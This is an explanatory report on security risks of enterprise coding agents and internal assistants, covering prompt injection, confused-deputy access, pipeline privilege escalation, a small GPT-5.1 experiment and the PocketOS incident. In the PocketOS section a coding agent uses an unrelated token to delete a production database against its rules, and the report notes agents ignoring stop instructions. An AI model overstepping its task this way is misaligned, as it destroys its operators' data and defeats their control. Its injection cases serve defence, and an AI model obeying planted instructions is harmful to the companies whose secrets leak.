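# Security Risks of Enterprise AI Agents That Combine Coding Copilots with Internal Tools

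## How coding copilots and internal assistants work, and what connects them

An enterprise AI agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, take actions inside a company's computer systems. Two kinds are common. Coding agents edit files, run commands and call outside services for software developers, whereas older coding copilots only suggested the next few lines of code. Internal assistants serve staff in general, reading and acting on company mail, documents, tickets and databases. Both run the same basic loop, in which the model reads some text, requests an action, receives the result as more text, and repeats until it requests no further action.

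An agent creates security risks because it reads material from many people while holding permissions that most of them lack. Someone who cannot log in to a company's systems may still be able to send an e-mail or file a bug report that the company's agent will read. Even without an attack, an agent can misread its task and delete the wrong thing.

Figures on use come from firms and projects with a stake in the technology, and they count users or downloads, not companies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026, with more than 1 million people using it for work outside software development. In the same month, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind an open standard for connecting tools to agents, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software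 kits. Downloads are a poor proxy for users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. The same announcement includes more concrete evidence from the software-monitoring firm Honeycomb, where agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries each month. Use is large and has spread well beyond programmers, but it remains unclear what share of companies run such agents and how much access they have given them.

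### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, breaks the cycle into five steps:

1. The program around the model sends it a prompt, which contains the user's request, standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent may call, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file edit or a request to a web service.
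2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both.
3. The program runs each tool and collects the results.
4. The results go back to the model, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and the user sees the final text.

The model can read or change files only by sending requests to the surrounding program, which developers call the harness, and the harness carries them out. The harness is ordinary code, so it can apply a rule the same way every time. A company can have it block certain tools or hold them for approval. When the harness rejects a call, the model receives the rejection as a result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not continue. The loop runs until the model stops, unless someone sets a limit on rounds or spending.

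A model's context is the text it reads at one time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent assembles this context. The list of tools and the vendor's instructions come near the top, followed by a description of what the agent may do on the machine, any company or project instructions, the current folder, and finally the user's request. After each round, the harness appends the tool call and its output and resends the full context, so each new prompt always begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

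### A failing test, round by round

Suppose a developer types, "Fix the failing sign-in test, and check the ticket it belongs to." This example is based on a session in Anthropic's documentation, with a ticket and a submission added.

| Round | What the agent does | What enters the context | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Instructions, tool list, project notes, the request | The vendor, the company, the developer |
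| 1 | Runs the tests | A log showing three failures | Authors of the tests and of any package that prints to the log |
| 2 | Reads the source file and the test file | Both files, with a comment that gives a ticket number | Anyone who has contributed code |
| 3 | Fetches the ticket | The description and every comment: sign-in fails for addresses with a plus sign | Support staff, developers, perhaps the customer who complained |
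| 4 | Edits the source file and reruns the tests | Confirmation of the edit, then three passes | The harness and the authors of the tests |
| 5 | Submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review | A link and the results of automatic checks | The code-hosting service |
| End | Stops | A short message to the developer | The model |

Nothing goes wrong here, but the developer never gave the agent a ticket number. The agent found it in a comment, which led it to the ticket tracker. The loop is useful because text from one round can steer the next, but an attacker can exploit this too. By round 5, the context contains text from perhaps a dozen people, only one of whom is the developer using the agent.

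The ticket from round 3 is still in the context in round 5, when the agent writes to the code-hosting service. In very long sessions, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early on may then be lost. A rule such as "never touch the live database" could disappear this way if the user only typed it at the start of the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep lasting rules in a project file.

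How much of all this a person sees depends on how the company runs the agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, defines six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete to agents that start their own tasks. An agent fixing the sign-in test could be at level 3, where the developer supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps, or at level 4, where the developer sees only the finished pull request. A mistake can already reach the developer's machine and connected services at level 3, and at level 4 it can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it. The levels describe how a product is used, so the same agent can be at level 2 in the morning and level 4 overnight.

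### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

In round 3 the agent needed a connector, a configured link between an agent and one company system, to reach the ticket tracker. Developers used to build a separate connector for each data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, replaced that practice with a common standard, described in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and the code editor Cursor all support MCP, according to *Model Context Protocol*, so a connector built for an office assistant will usually work with a coding agent too.

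The standard has three parts. The host is the application that the user runs and that connects to the model. The server is a small program that provides access to one system by offering tools, readable data and ready-made prompts. The client runs inside the host and handles communication with exactly one server.

Microsoft's *Work IQ overview*, for example, describes an MCP server that gives a coding agent such as GitHub Copilot access to a user's mail, meetings, documents and Teams messages. Work IQ was in public preview in May 2026. If a developer asks what the team decided about sign-in for the customer portal, the model finds a Work IQ tool in its list and requests it. The client passes the request to the server, which searches the user's Microsoft 365 data, and the result is added to the model's context alongside the source code. An administrator must first consent to this access, and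 the server can fetch only what the user already has permission to view.

That last restriction does limit who may read a message, but it doesn't filter messages by sender. Employees are allowed to open e-mail from strangers, so a stranger's words can reach the agent through the connector.

Under the design rules in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), an MCP server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host, however, gathers context from all the servers, and the model reads it together, so text from one server can still affect how the model uses another. For example, the ticket tracker cannot access the mailbox directly, but a sentence in a ticket can influence what the model next requests from the mailbox. A coding agent's own restrictions may not cover its connectors either. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, which limits what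 a program can read, change or contact, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and must enforce their own limits.

### Two products, one program

Connectors make a coding agent much like an internal assistant. The two differ mostly in their standing instructions, tools and credentials (the passwords, keys and logins that open other systems), and changing those turns one into the other.

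Vendors have openly built office assistants on the technology behind their coding tools. Anthropic's office assistant, Cowork, uses the same agentic architecture as Claude Code and supports connectors over MCP, according to the company's *Overview* of the product. The idea came from customers who, by Anthropic's account in Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), had already begun using Claude Code for nontechnical work. OpenAI followed in July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, an agent that includes Codex technology, connects to Slack, SharePoint, e-mail and customer databases, and can act on a schedule while its user is away.

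Coding copilots can also reach workplace data. A March 2026 post on one of Microsoft's developer blogs describes a setup in which GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, connected to Work IQ, lists unanswered email by priority and searches Teams chats for questions awaiting a reply. Microsoft (2026) presents this as a convenience, which it is, but the setup also lets a program that can run shell commands read the user's email and chats.

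Coding agents and internal assistants still differ in some ways. A coding agent normally starts with access to a shell, while an assistant normally starts with access to email. Vendors may also set different defaults and limits on the same underlying agent loop. The people supervising the agents differ too. A developer can usually judge whether a command looks wrong, but an accountant asked to approve the same command may have no way to tell. Even so, a security review based on the product's name will miss most of what matters. It is better to ask which tools the particular agent has, whose credentials it uses, and who can write the text it reads.

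### Why text can work as an instruction

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that its model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both mix trusted and untrusted content. It differs from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into misbehaving for them, because the user is the victim.

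The comparison with databases is useful mainly because of where it fails. If a website that looks up customers by surname pastes a visitor's input into the text of a database command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query. The site sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname purely as a value, so the database engine cannot treat anything the visitor types as a command.

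A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The model predicts the next token, or word fragment, from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation marks some of them as instructions and others as data. In the sign-in example, the developer's request, the source file and the customer's complaint form one sequence of tokens.

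Prompts do carry labels. Codex tags each item with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, with system items first, then developer, then user. Vendors also train models to prioritize real instructions over text that only looks like instructions, and they put markers around outside content. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but the model applies the weights inconsistently, whereas the database applies its rule without exception.

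Jha and colleagues raise a further difficulty with code, which is that software projects are full of legitimate instructions. The notes that come with a package list what to install, and the developer wants the agent to install it. The ticket in round 3 is in effect a request to make sign-in accept plus signs, and the agent's whole job is to act on that request. Knowing exactly which text came from outside would therefore not be enough to determine which of it the agent should act on.

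David C argues there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection, so companies should reduce its likelihood and limit its damage. Some products advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 314 hidden instructions in rule files for 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot and recorded success rates between 41% and 84%. Both products have changed since, so those rates are out of date, but the paper's reason for concern still applies. A successful injection makes a chatbot produce bad text, which its user can reject, whereas an agent may already have run the injected command.

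### Whose access the agent uses

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate access that is led to use it for someone who lacks that access. The agent in the example can read private source code that the customer who filed the ticket cannot. If wording in the ticket led the agent to paste some of that code into a reply, the customer would get the code through the agent's access, without breaking into anything.

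Engineers can usually repair a conventional confused deputy, for instance by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that they can be repaired in the same way. The article cites a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive, but an agent that had just read the customer's ticket would then hold only the customer's privileges, and a customer may not edit the source code. The company would have to split the task between one agent that reads the ticket and another that makes the change without ever seeing the ticket's raw text.

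The damage a confused agent can do depends on what it can access. Much of that access comes from ambient authority, meaning access a program has because of where it runs, without anyone granting it for the task. The Claude Code documentation presents this as a selling point: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If a developer has logged in to the company's cloud account, commands the agent runs later that day can use that login, even if its task is to fix a sign-in test that has nothing to do with the cloud. A developer's machine tends to hold many such credentials.

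The opposite policy, least privilege, gives a program only the access its task needs. For the sign-in test, that means reading one ticket, editing one repository (the store that holds a project's code), running its tests and opening a pull request. This list is easy to write with the table above, but before the first round nobody knew that the agent would need the ticket tracker's record of this complaint, or which files it would open. People hand work to agents partly to avoid planning these steps, and they tend to grant broad access to avoid interruptions. A company can still set limits for a task, such as one repository and no cloud account, and let the agent choose freely within them.

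### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of a set of tools. An attacker can easily get an agent to steal data when the agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out.

The sign-in task always meets the private-data condition because the source code is confidential. Whether it meets the other two depends on details the developer may never think about. If only employees can file tickets, the pull request goes to a private repository, and the agent's shell has no internet connection, an outsider has little chance to plant text and the agent has no obvious way to send data out. If customers can file tickets directly and the internet is switched on so that the agent can install a package, all three conditions hold, even though the wording of the task hasn't changed. Adding Work IQ extends the private data to the mailbox,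 which is also a source of untrusted content because anyone can write to it.

A single connector can be enough to leak private data. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it found there. When researchers report such flaws in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the path by which data could leave. A company that combines connectors itself has no vendor to do this, and MCP encourages such combinations.

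The test covers theft and nothing else. Cut off from the internet, an agent can still delete a database or slip a flaw into the code, and no attacker need be involved. Jha and colleagues put agents manipulated by an attacker and agents that are merely unreliable into one class of adversary. For choosing defences it helps to pull them apart, because a filter for malicious text does nothing about an honest blunder. A loop can take a wrong goal from four sources:

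- Through its own error, the model misjudges the task or the situation and takes a harmful step that nobody wanted.
- An outsider's text reaches the context through a ticket, an e-mail, a web page or a file, and the model follows it.
- An intruder who has taken over an account or a machine operates the agent as its user and gives it orders directly.
- A tampered component, such as an altered extension, package, connector or model, brings the attacker's purpose in with software that the company chose to trust.

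## The privileges these agents hold, and an experiment on their misuse

An agent with a wrong goal can do damage only through the access it holds, which depends mostly on where it runs. The same coding agent may run on a developer's laptop, in a vendor's cloud, or in the company's CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and deploys code. A company may also run one assistant for everyone, using a company login instead of each user's own.

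### Four places and what comes with them

The table below shows typical defaults. The laptop column is based on Claude Code, and the cloud column on GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. The pipeline column is based on Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, which explains how to run Claude Code in pipelines on the code-hosting service GitHub. The last column is based on a scenario in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), not a particular product, and real assistants may have fewer privileges.

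| | Developer's laptop | Build pipeline | Vendor's cloud workspace | Company-wide assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The developer's own saved logins and keys | A key for the model, a temporary token for the repository, and any other secret the job refers to | A restricted credential for one repository | One company credential for all users |
| Data it can read | Almost any file the developer can open | The repository, its issues and comments, test results | The repository it is working in | Source code and internal services, including some the person asking cannot open |
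| Changes it can make | Files in the project folder; beyond it, whatever an approved command can do | Code, issues and pull requests | One branch (a separate line of changes), which a person must review and merge | Whatever the company credential allows |
| Network reach | Any site, once the developer approves | The open internet, unless the company restricts it | GitHub and a list of allowed sites, mostly for downloading packages | Internal services and some channel to the outside |
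| Who granted the access | The developer, by starting the agent, within any limits the company sets | An administrator of the repository | Company administrators, by policy; a user with write access starts each task | The company, once, for everyone |

Most of the privileges in the laptop column are ambient authority, access the agent inherits without anyone choosing to grant it. Developers often keep keys in environment variables, named values that a program passes on to every program it starts, so a command the agent runs gets the keys whether it needs them or not. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even with the sandbox on, shell commands can by default read almost the whole computer, including credential files, and connectors that run on the laptop keep the developer's full access.

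In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something, according to Anthropic. But a developer who approves a command may not think about which credentials it can use. At the software company PocketOS, a token with far more access than the task required let a coding agent delete the production database, as the next section describes.

The cloud workspace is narrower because the vendor built it for this one purpose. In Anthropic's version, the agent never holds the user's real GitHub token. It holds a limited credential, which a proxy swaps for the real one. GitHub's agent never receives comments from people without write access to the repository, which removes one common source of untrusted content. However, GitHub notes that its firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell, not MCP servers or the steps that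 set up the machine. A company that adds a connector to the cloud agent may therefore create an outbound route that the firewall doesn't cover.

The company-wide assistant in Goel's scenario has a different problem. It uses a credential that belongs to the company, so an employee who cannot open a repository can ask the assistant what is in it. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, even though nobody has planted any text and everyone may be acting in good faith. Work IQ, the Microsoft connector described earlier, returns only what the person asking may already view.

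### Authority as a separate part of the agent

Goel, who works at Microsoft, describes an agent informally as four parts, A = (M, T, E, P):

- M is the language model.
- T is the set of tools it may call.
- E is the environment in which the tools run.
- P is the authority available there, such as credentials, permissions and network access.

Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and the agent can use the excess through its tools, especially when untrusted content influences which tools the model calls. In the sign-in example, the developer's cloud login is part of that excess, and the agent can use it through the shell. The tool list shows only "shell", which gives little idea of how much access it provides.

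The formula is mainly useful for separating M from P. Switching to a better language model changes M and may well reduce mistakes, but it leaves the cloud login in place. A company can remove that login without knowing anything about how the language model works. The formula does not provide a way to calculate the minimum, which is the hard part in practice.

Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", that attackers can influence them only through what they read, and that the surrounding systems work as designed. This covers an agent's own errors and outsiders' text. It leaves out tampered components, and intruders come in only through the third of these scenarios:

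- **A coding agent with a shell.** The agent runs in a container, an isolated package of software, with keys in its environment variables and access to internal services. It reads instructions that an attacker has planted in a project's documentation and runs commands as part of what looks like ordinary analysis. The commands inherit the keys, and the keys leave with an outgoing request.
- **An agent that can start pipeline jobs.** The agent's own container is well confined, but the jobs it starts have production credentials and permission to deploy. It follows a malicious comment in a pull request and starts a job that deploys to production without proper approval.
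- **A company-wide assistant.** Users can get at material beyond their own permissions. An intruder who takes over one employee's account can get at it too, and can have the assistant send it out.

None of the three involves a software flaw. Each component works as its designers intended, so a company could install every security update and still be exposed.

### How a pipeline raises an agent's privileges

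Suppose the agent fixing the sign-in test works in a sandbox with no production credentials. It submits its change, and the pipeline runs the project's tests on the new code. Tests are programs, and the agent may have edited them. If the job that runs them also has access to a key for publishing the product, code the agent wrote can use that key, even though the agent never had it.

Goel calls this privilege amplification. It requires that the agent can start a job, directly or by submitting code, and can influence what the job runs. The formula A = (M, T, E, P) doesn't fully capture this risk, because P describes only the agent's own environment. A reviewer assessing the agent's effective authority would also have to count the authority of every job that meets both conditions. Sandboxing the agent doesn't reduce the authority it gains through those jobs.

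On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository defines the jobs. GitHub gives each job a fresh token that works only for that repository and expires when the job ends. But GitHub's *Compromised runners* points out that anyone with write access to the repository can create or edit a workflow and so raise the token's permissions. An older edition of GitHub's security guide adds that write access includes read access to every secret configured in the repository. An agent that may edit workflows can therefore have, in effect, many more credentials than its list of permissions suggests.

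Product packaging can widen the gap further. Anthropic's pipeline integration relies on three of its GitHub app's permissions: repository contents, issues and pull requests. The official app also requests several others, including write access to workflows, because other Claude products share it. GitHub doesn't let customers accept only some of an app's permissions, so a company that wants to grant only those three must create its own app. The integration does limit what Claude can do with these permissions. For example, a run that starts from a plain-text prompt has no shell access until the workflow grants it. The default installation still departs from the principle of least privilege.

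Several controls can stop the escalation. Unless the company turns this protection off, the Copilot cloud agent's changes don't start any jobs until a person with write access reviews the code and clicks a button. A company can also keep its most powerful keys in a protected environment, where GitHub withholds them from a job until a designated reviewer approves. Both controls require a person's approval when the agent's authority would grow, which seems a better use of attention than approving every command on a laptop. Another GitHub rule stops most actions taken with a job's token from starting further jobs. It is meant to prevent accidental endless loops and makes exceptions for two kinds of event, so a company shouldn't count on it for security.

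Some agents run inside the pipeline from the start and need no escalation. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns against giving an AI assistant secrets or a token with write permissions in a workflow that strangers can trigger. Anthropic's integration rejects users without write access by default. That check covers only who starts the run, so an employee can still start one on an issue that a stranger wrote. Comments on GitHub have led three coding agents to leak keys from pipelines, a case discussed later.

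### Eighty runs with GPT-5.1

To see whether these risks appear in practice, Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with tools to read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start pipelines. Four scenarios covered four of the paper's six risk categories, leaving out secrets that leak indirectly, for instance through error logs, and harmful changes that persist after a task. The agent ran each scenario ten times without protection and ten times with a defence chosen for that scenario, for a total of 80 runs.

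Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, reading a secret or sending data out. Goel separately counted leaks, meaning runs in which a secret appeared in the output, the logs or a network request.

| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs | Runs with a leak | Task success | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when reading and writing files would do | Allow only listed tools | 40% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 70% → 60% | +36.4 s |
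| The agent follows instructions planted in repository files | Filter the content it reads | 90% → 50% | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% | +3,218.6 s |
| The agent reaches secrets in environment variables | Remove the secrets from the environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | +22.7 s |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Check the script against a policy | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −207.9 s |

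"Unsafe" covers very different behaviors. In the first scenario, the agent leaked nothing in any run, but it used a more powerful tool than the job needed, which is bad practice but not yet an incident. In the other three scenarios, the leak rate matches the unsafe rate.

Filtering was the weakest defence and by far the slowest. Goel explains that the planted instructions sat inside material the agent needed for its task, so the filter had trouble telling them from legitimate text, and the agent kept retrying to work around the passages the filter removed. The paper doesn't state whether its times are per run or totals for ten runs, so the filter added either almost 54 minutes per run or a little over five. Either delay would annoy a developer. The policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls.

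One fewer task in ten succeeded with the allowlist, which is too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. The allowlist would probably cause more failures in a real company, where many legitimate tasks need the shell.

### How much ten runs can show

Zero unsafe runs in ten may sound like a solved problem. Suppose that, with the defence on, each run still has some probability p of being unsafe, and that the runs are independent. The probability that all ten are safe is then (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the largest p that the result leaves reasonably open, set this equal to 5%:

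(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741

p ≈ 0.259

A defence that fails in about 26% of runs would produce ten safe runs in a row one time in twenty. That 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the experiment alone cannot rule out any rate below it. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 runs without a failure.

The calculation ignores how the defence works, but for two of the scenarios we can take that into account. An agent cannot call a shell that the harness has removed from its list of tools, and a command cannot read a key from an environment that no longer contains it. If the defence works as designed, those zeros follow from its design, and the ten runs mainly confirm that Goel set it up correctly. The policy check, however, has to recognise a dangerous script and might miss one written another way, so the 26% applies there in full.

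The content filter's effect is also uncertain. Unsafe runs fell from nine of ten to five of ten, which Goel reports as a 44% relative reduction. A Fisher exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives about a 7% chance of a drop at least that large if the filter had no effect. The filter may well help, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

More runs of the same four scenarios wouldn't establish how a company's own agents behave. Repetition measures how much one model's behavior varies on one task, but gives little evidence about how it would respond to a different planted instruction or a messier repository. GPT-5.1 is also an older model, and a newer one might follow planted instructions less often, so the 90% shouldn't be read as a current rate. Goel acknowledges this and presents the experiment as an illustration, not an estimate of how common the problems are.

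Goel tested each defence in only one scenario and so missed what may be the most useful comparison, which is running the agent that reads planted instructions in an environment with no secrets to steal. By the paper's reasoning, removing the secrets should work well there, because the agent might still follow the instructions but would have less to leak. Goel recommends combining defences, such as a sandbox with a policy on tool use, but didn't test any combination.

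Removing access that an agent's task doesn't need gives a company protection that doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. Goel's results offer much less reassurance when the task requires both the access and the untrusted text.

### Surveys of breached companies

The available evidence on whether real companies grant too much access comes largely from firms that sell products and services to limit it. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly one in five organisations in its latest survey had suffered an attack on AI models or applications. Of those, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, and fewer than half were actively securing "non-human identities", which are accounts used by programs rather than people. The same page advertises IBM Guardium, a data-security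 product, and IBM's data-security services.

The research firm Ponemon Institute conducted the survey, which IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed. It covers 602 organisations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Because all of them had a breach, the figures don't measure how common AI breaches are among companies in general. The year before, IBM (2025) put the share with AI breaches at 13%, and 97% of those organisations lacked the controls. The rise to one in five could equally reflect weaker security or wider use of AI.

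The 92% should also be compared with the rate among organisations that had no AI breach, because most organisations in the survey lacked such controls. If 40% of the whole sample had them, but only 8% of the fifth with an AI breach did, then about 48% of the others must have had them. That gap would be large, but the calculation assumes that the 40% and the 8% measure the same thing, and an organisation that has just had an AI breach is more likely to conclude that its controls weren't "proper". Better-run companies may also have both more controls and fewer breaches for unrelated reasons.

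The causes IBM lists fit Goel's argument better than the headline figure does. The most common were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (27%) and misconfigured cloud systems (27%), both part of the environment around the model. Prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds of AI incident, averaging $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches overall.

Even so, "access controls on AI" may refer to who can use a model, while the concern with agents is what the model's tools can reach. A company could require a password for its assistant and still run it under a credential that opens every repository. A survey would have to compare the permissions each agent holds with those its tasks require to measure excessive access directly, and IBM's published findings include no such comparison.

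## How a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. No attacker was involved. The agent was working on an unrelated task when it ran into a problem with a credential, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting storage that turned out to hold the live database.

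The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day. Three days later, the hosting company, Railway, published its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### One request to the hosting company

PocketOS was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it encountered what Crane calls a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't say what the task was or which credential was involved.

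The agent then set out to delete a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions, and Railway deleted the volume. This erased both the production database and its backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

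It is less certain why a fix in staging reached production. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. Some independent evidence suggests they may have. The request Crane published specifies a volume but no environment, while code in an earlier Railway post by Abdelwahab looks up storage by both volume and environment. One identifier could therefore cover storage in several environments, and a request that gave only the identifier could affect all of it.

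### What made the deletion possible

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed almost any other action in the account, including deleting volumes. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this when issuing it, and concludes in the post that every Railway token is "effectively root", the engineers' term for unlimited access. Abdelwahab disagrees, because Railway also issues tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and a project token can cover just one environment. PocketOS had the broadest type, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

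Both have a point. Narrower tokens existed, but as Abdelwahab describes them, they limit which systems a token can reach, not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, as seems likely, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database. A staging-only token would have kept production safe but couldn't have managed the live domains. So Crane's request for tokens limited by operation addresses a gap that the narrower tokens leave.

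Railway also carried out the deletion immediately. Volumes deleted from its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but volumes deleted through the API did not. Another customer had already discovered this after losing a volume around 13 April. In the support thread about that loss, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and pointed out that this was in the API documentation.

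Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or e-mail. An agent that can look up a volume's name can also type it, so the first suggestion doesn't meet that requirement. Approval by text message or e-mail works only if the agent has no access to the phone or mailbox, and an agent with an e-mail connector may well have it. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the API. A delay works if someone notices the loss in time, even if nobody judged the request correctly in advance. Crane had noticed the loss and alerted Railway within ten minutes.

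The backups were a third weakness. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a customer who relied on them effectively kept both copies in one place. PocketOS's most recent copy elsewhere was three months old. The blog post *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026) adds that the same documentation described backups as a new feature still under development, which was a good reason to keep a recent copy with another provider.

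Finally, the agent had been given written rules against this kind of action, in both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules, according to Crane. But these rules were only text in the model's context, and neither the harness nor Railway enforced them. The one rule the agent quoted word for word concerned destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. A person would see that the same caution applies to a database, but a filter built from the literal rule would have allowed the request.

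Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent ignored instructions to stop. Crane doesn't say in the post whether the agent needed approval before running commands, so it is unclear whether an approval prompt failed or never appeared.

A similar accident happened in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, which offers both a coding agent and hosting, deleted a customer's production data while working in development. In response, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases, as Fortune (2025) reported. Replit could make this change because it controlled both the agent and the database. At PocketOS, the agent and the storage came from different companies, and the token that connected them was in a file neither vendor managed.

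### What PocketOS recovered, and when

PocketOS got its data back about two days after the deletion. Both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume, and Crane alerts Railway. |
| Saturday 25 April | PocketOS runs on the three-month-old backup. Crane helps customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails, and publishes the post. Railway still cannot say whether recovery is possible. |
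| Sunday 26 April | Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, get in touch, and Railway restores the data within 30 minutes. |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its account of the incident. |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's message about the recovery to 27 April. Time zones could explain the difference. The 30 minutes are counted from the conversation between Cooper and Crane, not from the deletion.

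Many reports of permanent loss seem to be based on Crane's post, which was published before the recovery. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reported that PocketOS was still running on the old backup, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. Railway says that the agent's request made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway also kept separate off-site copies for disasters. Crane was therefore wrong that the backups were gone, though the statement fairly described what a customer could see.

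It is less clear whether every record was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* refers only to a more recent backup, which could lack entries made just before the deletion. Neither company has reported such a gap. Even if the recovery was complete, PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday without records of the people arriving to collect cars.

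### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, taken a destructive step nobody requested, and not read Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given." PC Gamer took this to mean that the agent had knowingly broken its guidelines.

The reply came from one more round of the agent loop. The model received the session record, including its rules and the deletion, and a question from a user who had just lost a database, then generated a plausible answer. A colleague reading the same record could have written much the same list of faults. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also notes that studies have found AI agents telling users what they want to hear, and an apology was the obvious response here.

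A log of the session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before sending the request. It couldn't confirm the reply's claims that the agent "guessed" or that it deleted the volume to fix the mismatch. Quoting a rule afterwards also doesn't prove that the rule influenced the model's choice of tool call. Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. The explanation of the motive depends on that self-diagnosis, but the evidence for the deletion doesn't, because Railway confirms the request, the token and the result.

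PocketOS or Cursor could learn more about why the agent deleted the volume by replaying the session many times in an isolated copy of the environment, starting just before the deletion. If the agent kept trying to delete the volume after they reworded the rules, the wording probably wasn't the cause. If it stopped once the error message clearly explained the mismatch, that would be better evidence about its reasons than anything it wrote afterwards.

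### Who was to blame

In the post, Crane blames Cursor for safeguards that failed and, more severely, Railway for a design that put all its customers at risk. Abdelwahab replies that the request carried a valid token and that the API treated it like any other. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had used an old route that lacked the delay. Railway changed that route within days and promised to make token permissions clearer, which nearly concedes Crane's main technical complaints. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

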